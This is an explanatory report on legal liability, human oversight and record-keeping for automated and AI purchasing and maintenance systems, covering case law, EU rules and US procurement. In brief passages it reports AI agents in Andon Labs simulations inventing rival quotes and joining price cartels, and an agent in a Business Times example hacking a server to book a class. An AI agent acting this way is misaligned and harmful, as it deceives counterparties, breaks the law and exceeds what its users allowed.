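Quoine also argued that the trades were a mistake. A contract can fail if one party was wrong about a basic term and the other knew it. Since a program has no knowledge in the legal sense, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. B2C2 might have lost if he had chosen the price to exploit other people's errors, or had learned of the fault and let the software run. The judges accepted that he had chosen the price mainly to protect his firm. They also held that the customers'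 mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades. The court would not review the results of the trades, because both sides had chosen to trade through software without reserving a right to review them.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords." He thought a court should cancel such a contract if anyone who learned the facts would immediately see a fundamental error. B2C2 had recognised the breakdown as soon as it saw the trades the next morning, and reversing them would have harmed nobody.

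The disagreement matters to purchasing departments. Suppose a supplier's website lists a $900 pump at $9 and a firm's software orders 50 of them. Under the majority's test, the firm could probably keep the pumps if its programmer had only set the software to buy at the lowest price, but probably not if he had designed it to look for misplaced decimal points. Under Mance's test, the supplier could probably cancel in both cases.

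The majority's test is also harder to apply to language-model agents because it covers deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Nobody programs an agent's answers in this way, so a court might instead look at the agent's instructions and at what the people running it knew. A firm would be in a weak position if it saw in its records that its agent was exploiting pricing errors and let it continue.

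It is safer to settle in the contract who answers for the system's decisions. For example, the contract could give either side 24 hours to cancel any order priced more than 30% above or below the last agreed price. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for automated contracts between businesses, but the European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 version.

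### Rulings and bills on AI agents

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity because its shopping assistant logged in to customers' Amazon accounts. On 4 August 2026, a US appeals court lifted an order that had blocked the assistant. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court concluded that under anti-hacking laws the customer, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, partly because the assistant worked through the customer's own computer. The ruling is preliminary, and the court might decide differently about an agent that acts more independently or contacts the website directly.

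Ballard Spahr (2026) adds that retailers can still enforce their websites' terms of service. A firm whose agent logs in to suppliers' websites should therefore check whether the sites' terms allow it, and should not expect the agent's vendor to take the blame.

Dickinson Wright notes that the United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents. On 1 October 2026, two senators announced a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, that could make the developers of agents and the businesses that run them liable, even criminally, when the agents hack into other systems. The bill would not settle who pays for goods an agent orders, such as 2,000 pairs of goggles.

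Existing law covers much of what an AI purchasing agent might do wrong. Under the UN model law, using an automated system does not excuse a party that breaks a legal rule. A firm whose agent invents a rival quote or joins a price cartel, as agents did in Andon Labs' simulations, could not defend itself by blaming the software.

### Recovering the money from the vendor

A firm that has to honour a mistaken order may try to recover its loss from the agent's vendor. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that is supposed to buy 10 chairs at $100 each but gets stuck in a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times. The firm owes $100,000 instead of $1,000. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of, say, $24,000, the firm can recover at most about a quarter of the extra cost. To recover more, it would have to prove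 something worse than an ordinary error, such as gross negligence.

The firm may recover nothing. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A daily spending limit of $2,000 would have protected the firm far better than a right to sue.

### Compensation for injuries

An injured person can usually sue anyone whose carelessness caused the injury. Proving that carelessness caused it can be difficult with AI agents, because several companies may each control part of the system. According to The Business Times, a defendant only needs to have foreseen the general kind of harm to be liable. A firm that lets software postpone inspections can foresee breakdowns, so it would struggle to defend itself by saying it didn't expect a particular one.

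The European Union's revised product liability rules make some of these claims easier. They apply to products marketed after 9 December 2026 and expressly treat software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume the defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it must disclose, or if a defect is likely but too complex for the injured person to prove.

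If a monitoring system fails to stop a press and a worker loses a finger, the worker could claim compensation from the system's manufacturer. The manufacturer remains fully liable to the worker even if a technician also made a mistake, such as approving the system's wrong recommendation. It also remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce. A plant that develops its own predictor, or substantially modifies one it bought, can itself count as the manufacturer.

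Only individuals can claim under these rules, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for work. If the software ruins a gearbox, the plant has to rely on its contract with the vendor or on ordinary negligence law.

Employers have separate duties that they cannot pass on to a vendor. In the EU, an employer must ensure workers' safety in every aspect of their work and keep equipment safe through adequate maintenance, even if it hires outside specialists. US law requires employers to provide a workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm, though injured employees usually claim workers' compensation instead of suing their employer. An unread warning from the software could be strong evidence against the employer, because it suggests the employer should have known about the hazard. A plant that installs condition monitoring therefore needs enough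 staff to respond to its warnings.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, but generally not a sign-off on each decision. Under Article 14, providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
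- interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

How much oversight is needed depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. A separate article requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. A firm could meet these requirements by having people review only the exceptions, but might not meet them if the person signing off cannot interpret the output.

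Under the Act, a maintenance system can be high-risk if it is a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of a safety component. AI that closes a gas valve when it detects dangerous pressure probably counts too, but AI that picks the cheapest month to repaint the pipes does not.

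A system that predicts pump failures at a waterworks is a borderline case. It is more likely to count as high-risk if a missed failure could directly endanger people or the water supply, and less likely if separate alarms protect the pumps and the predictions only reduce overtime. Similar systems for office chillers or a consumer-goods company's trucks are outside this part of the list. AI in industrial machinery can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an independent safety assessment under EU law.

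The Act's high-risk rules usually don't cover ordinary purchasing software, because buying goods is not on the list of high-risk uses. A simple reorder rule written by people may not even count as AI. But the list includes systems that assign work based on employees' individual behaviour or traits, or that evaluate their performance. Software that gives urgent repairs to whichever technician it rates as fastest could therefore be high-risk, even if the repairs are routine, and so could software that ranks planners by the quality of their overrides.

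None of these high-risk duties apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

### Who may commit public money

The US government is harder to bind to a contract than a private firm. Only a contracting officer can sign one on its behalf, and only within the limits of a written appointment. For small purchases, up to $15,000 in most cases since October 2025, agencies can authorise other employees to buy, often by card. The Supreme Court decided in 1947 that anyone who deals with the government bears the risk that its representative lacks authority. If an agency's software placed an order without an authorised official's approval, the supplier might go unpaid unless an official with the necessary power later approved it.

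An official does not have to read every order. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys parts for the US military, has standing terms for small purchases in which software evaluates the quotes and makes the award. The authority comes from officials who decide in advance which purchases the software may handle.

Similarly, under federal law, the official who certifies a payment can be personally liable if it is improper. But agencies may check smaller payments by statistical sampling, and the law protects an official who follows the sampling procedure in good faith. Federal employees also may not commit more money than Congress has provided, so an agency's software should check the available funds before each order.

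### Does a named approver secure accountability?

A signature shows whom to ask after something goes wrong, but the person who signed may not have been able to prevent it. Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure often falls on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish compares it to the operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

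One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed whether the controls had sent a valve the signal to close, not whether it had closed. The valve was stuck open and the operators did not realise it, but much of the blame still fell on them.

A planner who approves 300 orders in three hours has an average of 36 seconds for each. The planner sees only what the software's designers chose to show, but the planner's name is on every order.

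The argument for making one person responsible is that shared responsibility makes it easy to do nothing. If the purchasing department, the IT department and the vendor each control part of the system, each can wait for the others to fix it. A manager who has to explain every month why 2% of the orders were wrong has a good reason to find the cause.

A fatal crash in 2018 gives some support to both sides. An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety operator was looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Federal investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. The operator was partly to blame because she could have braked, but only Uber could change the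 conditions that made inattention likely.

Elish's objection is most convincing when the named person can only approve or reject the system's decisions, while the case for naming someone assumes that this person can change the system. A firm can take account of both by naming someone to be in charge of the system's rules and limits.

| | Person who signs each order | Owner of the rules and limits |
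|---|---|---|
| Decides | Whether one order goes ahead | Which orders the software may place, and when it must stop |
| Can correct | An error visible in that order | The cause of a repeated error |
| Should answer for | Approving an order with an obvious error | Leaving a known fault in place or setting no limit |
| Should not answer for | A false figure that looked normal | A fault that somebody else stopped the owner from fixing |

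In the earlier example of outdated price estimates, the owner, not the planners, should answer for the lack of an alarm on average prices. If the owner asked for one in March and the finance director refused to pay for it, the finance director should answer instead.

The owner needs time, a budget, the audit results, and the authority to lower a limit or stop the system without asking anyone. The owner should need another person's sign-off to raise a limit, in keeping with the separation of duties. Individual signatures still make sense when the person signing has examined what they are approving, as when an authorised mechanic releases an aircraft.

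### What a record must contain

Without records, a firm cannot tell whether the owner, an approver or the vendor could have prevented a loss. The records of an agent's work may be hard to collect. ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit vacates Amazon injunction; AI agent logs emerge as eDiscovery issue* warns that they can be split between the user's device, the user's account and an outside provider's systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that providers of purchasing agents use action logs, among other things, to manage their own risks. A firm should make sure its contract entitles it to a copy of those logs.

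For each order or work order, the record should contain:

- the time and the exact version of the model, rules and instructions
- the data the system used, as they were at that moment, including the original quotes or sensor readings
- the decision, the main alternatives, and any probability or score behind it
- the limits in force, the result of each automatic check, and who last changed the limits
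- every message the agent sent or received, and every action it took in another system
- whether a person reviewed the decision, what their screen showed, how long they took, and what they changed and why
- what happened afterwards, such as the delivery, a cancellation, or what a technician found inside the machine

A firm can rerun a deterministic program on the stored data to see why it made a decision. This may not work with a language-model agent, which can give a different answer the second time, so the original messages matter more. The agent's written reasoning is also worth keeping. In an example in The Business Times, an agent hacked a server to book a class for its user, and its reasoning showed that it would normally have asked her first. But such text can leave out what influenced the decision, so it cannot replace a record of what the agent read and did.

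Ordinary software should write the record, and neither the agent nor its administrator should be able to change it. Storage is cheap, since 5,000 orders a week at 200 kilobytes each take up about 52 gigabytes a year.

The EU AI Act requires firms to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but many disputes start later. In the United States, a buyer or seller generally has four years to sue over a sale of goods. An EU product liability claim can arise up to ten years after the product went on the market, or later for injuries that are slow to appear. Firms should therefore keep purchase records for at least four years, and maintenance records for dangerous machines for at least ten.

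A firm can test its records before it needs them. Every quarter, someone outside the purchasing team could pick ten old orders at random and try to work out why the software placed each one and who could have stopped it. If this takes more than a day or depends on asking the vendor, the firm should fix the records before raising the software's limits.
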